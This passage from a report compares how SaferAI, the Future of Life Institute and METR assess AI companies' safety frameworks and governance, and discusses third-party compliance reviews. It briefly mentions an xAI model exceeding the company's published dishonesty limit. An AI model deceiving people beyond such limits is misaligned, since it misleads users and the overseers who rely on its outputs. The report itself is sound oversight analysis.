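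The 2024 ratings covered everything a company had published. Stelling and colleagues considered only the frameworks, because a framework commits a company to future conduct, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Counting every document would also have favored companies that publish a lot.

The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They have four equally weighted parts, including risk governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% if it partially addresses the criterion, and up to 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

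Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These are low partly because the study measured recent documents against what older industries developed over decades. But a company that copied the best-scoring provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75% for governance, while the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies haven't adopted good governance practices that already exist. The equivalent figure for risk analysis was only 39%, so that area may need new methods.

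The table shows the governance scores and the six criteria closest to this report's four provisions. The weights follow from those in the study.

| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risk governance | 100% | 49% | 35% | 12% | 16% | 15% | 25% | 21% |
| Owners for each risk | 6% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
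| Executive risk officer | 3% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 10% | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 10% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| External audit | 10% | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Speak-up culture | 3% | 90% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Microsoft scored higher than Anthropic on risk ownership because it assigns decisions to senior executives, even though it doesn't give their titles. Anthropic lost marks because it was unclear whether its Responsible Scaling Officer owned the risks or checked the people who did.

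OpenAI also scored much higher than Anthropic on board oversight. The criterion is a board committee on risk, which OpenAI has. Anthropic's board had to approve every amendment to its policy, a power that OpenAI's framework doesn't give its board, but this accounted for only part of Anthropic's 25% score.

Amazon's 50% for external audit is the hardest score to reconcile with its framework, which doesn't provide for an outside compliance review. The criterion also covers outside reviews of risks and safeguards, so a company can earn marks for having outsiders test its models. This score accounts for about 5 of Amazon's 21 points.

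Noncompliance reporting makes up about 3% of the governance score and less than 1% of the overall score, so a company could remove all its protections for employees with little effect on its ranking.

G42 scored 38% on governance, behind only Anthropic. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A framework written with SaferAI's advice was likely to fit SaferAI's criteria, though that doesn't make the score wrong.

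### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms and preparation for extreme risks. It doesn't grade Microsoft or Amazon. The institute selects companies mainly by the capability of their models, so leaving these two out isn't a judgment about their safety.

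The institute's staff collected public evidence and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks | Governance and Accountability |
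|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but their grades changed less than these moves suggest. Both had a D in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Meta has since risen one step, to a D+. xAI now has a failing grade, though its score is only just below 0.7, the value of a D- on the usual grade-point scale.

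The governance section of a framework is one of four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain. If the experts had weighted those four equally, it would have determined about 4% of a company's overall score. The Governance and Accountability domain doesn't grade that section. One of its four indicators covers the company's legal structure, and the other three cover whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

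xAI's F therefore reveals little about its governance section. The index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI also didn't return the survey, for the first time since the first edition.

The recommendations are more useful than the grades for judging governance provisions. The index recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, arrange independent audits and clarify which internal body can halt a release without the executives' agreement. The recommendations for Meta include setting up audits of its framework.

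The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts decided the grades. Both groups put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the assessments were completely separate.

### METR's count of provisions

METR surveys frameworks but doesn't grade them. Its December 2025 survey credits all twelve companies with some form of accountability, but finds capability thresholds, the feature frameworks are best known for, in only nine of the frameworks.

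Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies and found governance weak at most of them. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR's category includes both Anthropic, which scored 49%, and Google DeepMind, which scored 12%.

### Which grades are out of date

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's version 2.2, xAI's August 2025 text, and the 2025 frameworks of Meta and Microsoft. All four companies have since replaced those documents, which METR also compared. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, the study used the latest texts discussed in this report.

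The study's published weights make it possible to estimate how some scores would change:

- **Meta** would gain most. Suppose its April 2026 framework earned 75% for risk owners, as Microsoft's did, 50% for speak-up culture, and 25% each for a risk officer and internal audit. Its governance score would rise from 15% to about 24%, almost level with Microsoft.
- **xAI** would lose its marks for protected reporting and probably those for audits, taking it from 16% to about 11%. Removing the promise to employees accounts for only 2.5 of those points.
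- **Microsoft** would barely move on governance, because the 2026 changes mostly affected testing. Its 75% for evaluation frequency, in another part of the study, is less secure now that it has ended the deeper assessments every six months.
- **Anthropic** would probably keep its lead on governance but might lose first place overall. It scored 50% for its policy on pausing development. If its weaker 2026 commitments earned 10%, its total would fall by 1.3 points, and it led OpenAI by only about one.

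These estimates hold every other criterion constant, and SaferAI's reviewers might judge the new texts differently.

The July index is more recent, but it used evidence only up to 3 June 2026. That was late enough to include Meta's new framework but too early for the one xAI adopted on 30 June or Anthropic's version 3.4, from July. xAI's F therefore applies to its previous framework, which promised regular internal reviews of xAI's compliance and anonymous reporting. The removal of those promises would be a further reason to mark xAI down in an updated index.

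### Why the assessors disagree

Assessors disagree most clearly over Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch, the watchdog site that criticized xAI's framework, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They say the scores differ because AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also consider things like safety research and model cards, while SaferAI credits Meta for detailed commitments on modeling threats and monitoring released models.

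This explanation works for the overall grades, but the July index also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on safety frameworks, where it used SaferAI's indicators. Timing doesn't explain that ranking, because the index covered Meta's stronger 2026 text and SaferAI's study didn't. The most likely remaining cause is that the experts could choose their own weights. For example, a reviewer who cared most about Google DeepMind's coverage of misalignment and manipulation could reasonably prefer its framework, even though Meta's gives more detail on who makes decisions.

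SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute graded xAI differently because they assessed different things. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for speak-up culture because the company's August 2025 framework promised protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute gave it an F in a domain that also covers the quality of the whistleblowing policy and the company's record, so a promise in a framework is not enough for a good grade.

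SaferAI gave Meta 0% for speak-up culture because the company's 2025 framework didn't mention the subject, so the score didn't reflect Meta's wider whistleblowing policy or its treatment of dissent. The index considered both. It found the policy's quality reasonable, but criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which undermined the policy.

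Such assessments are hard to keep current, as Google DeepMind's entry shows. According to the study's table of revisions, the company's score fell because version 3.0 of its framework no longer names the three councils involved in safety decisions. But in the company summary at the back, Google DeepMind is still praised for having those councils.

Neither method is clearly better. SaferAI publishes its weights, quotations and reasons, so outsiders can redo the calculation, as above. The index can factor in broken promises, but it keeps individual experts' grades confidential, which makes its results harder to check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a method between the two, with letter grades on seven criteria broken down into 21 indicators. The paper offers the rubric as a tool for others and includes only a sample grading.

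### Is published text a fair measure?

A low score may just mean that a company doesn't publish much. Microsoft and Amazon are large listed companies with long experience of auditors and compliance departments, but they scored 25% and 21% on governance. Amazon described a central governance team in its answers to the OECD questionnaire, but not in its framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal controls could score below one that documents its controls better.

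High scores can also mislead, because a company can easily make promises it doesn't expect to have to keep. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the study classifies as leaders in model capability. Smaller developers may have better ideas, but they may also face less pressure to put ambitious commitments into practice.

There is some evidence that companies have departed from their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A card appeared later. They add that Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded thresholds that were in xAI's February draft but not in the final August version. This is suggestive, but the draft applied only to models that xAI hadn't yet begun to develop, so it may not have covered Grok 4.

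Individual cases can't establish whether companies with better frameworks behave better. Stelling and colleagues leave that question to future research and suggest using model reports, case studies and interviews. Counting known breaches would give the wrong answer, because a company with vaguer promises would have fewer known breaches for the same conduct. Outsiders caught xAI exceeding its dishonesty limit because xAI had published the limit as a number, and Anthropic's late evaluations counted as a lapse because its policy had set a deadline.

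The main argument for grading text is that outsiders and employees can hold a company only to what it has written. An unpublished control may work well for years, but a new executive can abolish it without anyone outside noticing. Employees' reports and enforcement under SB 53 also depend on the written rules.

Stelling and colleagues argue that the risk of lawsuits is not a good reason for companies to avoid detailed promises, because that risk is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. They add that flexibility helps when a company uses a framework to develop its own thinking, but outsiders need firm commitments to check the company against. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to developing a company's thinking than to outside checks.

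On balance, the scores are a fair measure of how far a company has bound itself, but they don't measure well how safely it operates. Amazon's 21% is a reasonable basis for arguing that Amazon should publish more, but not that its models are more dangerous than OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute's broader assessment has the same problem, because it also relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

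### Checking practice through compliance reviews

Better evidence about practice would have to come from someone with access to the company. Homewood and colleagues describe how third-party compliance reviews could work. The reviews they propose would be voluntary, unlike the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028.

They expect reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it. Research has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and staff may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. Reviews could also benefit competitors. Companies such as OpenAI make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do, so credible evidence that a rival is keeping its promises would weaken one excuse for lowering standards.

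A reviewer could read the framework and form a general opinion, or first turn it into a list of controls and check each one. In the postponed-evaluation example, one control might require staff to complete the biological evaluation before anyone approves a release. The reviewer would compare the dates of the test results and the approval, and would easily see that the approval came first.

Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition:

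| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and a model-evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| How do they check? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a full list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review happened | The overall result | A summary report |
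| What happens after a breach? | No delay to any release or training | Some delays until a few key areas comply | Some delays until all key areas comply |
| How often? | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The suggestion to pair firms reflects a shortage of suitable reviewers. Accounting firms know how to examine records and question managers but may not understand a biological evaluation. Evaluation firms such as METR understand the evaluations but may have less auditing skill. People from METR helped write the paper, so METR isn't a neutral party to the suggestion.

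The most serious objection is that a reviewer might see how a company protects its model weights, and a leak of those details could help a thief or a hostile government. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to get into Capital One's customer data. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive papers in a supervised room, recording which files each reviewer opens and limiting what any one reviewer can see. Banks and cloud providers already allow outside security reviews, which can also find weaknesses before an attacker does.

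Reviews also take money and staff time. Lawyers have to oversee disclosure, managers negotiate the terms, and employees sit for interviews. Some of this burden is the same for a small company as for a large one, which may justify the minimalist version for a start-up but is a weak excuse for Meta, Microsoft or Amazon.

Compliance reviews can also reach wrong results. Employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and a mistaken finding of compliance could create false confidence. Even an accurate finding depends on how specific the framework's rules are. A reviewer of Google DeepMind couldn't find that the wrong person had approved an amendment, because version 3.0 of its framework doesn't specify who should approve amendments. A company with vague rules could therefore pass its review more easily than one with strict rules, unless the reviewer also judged whether the framework was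 adequate.
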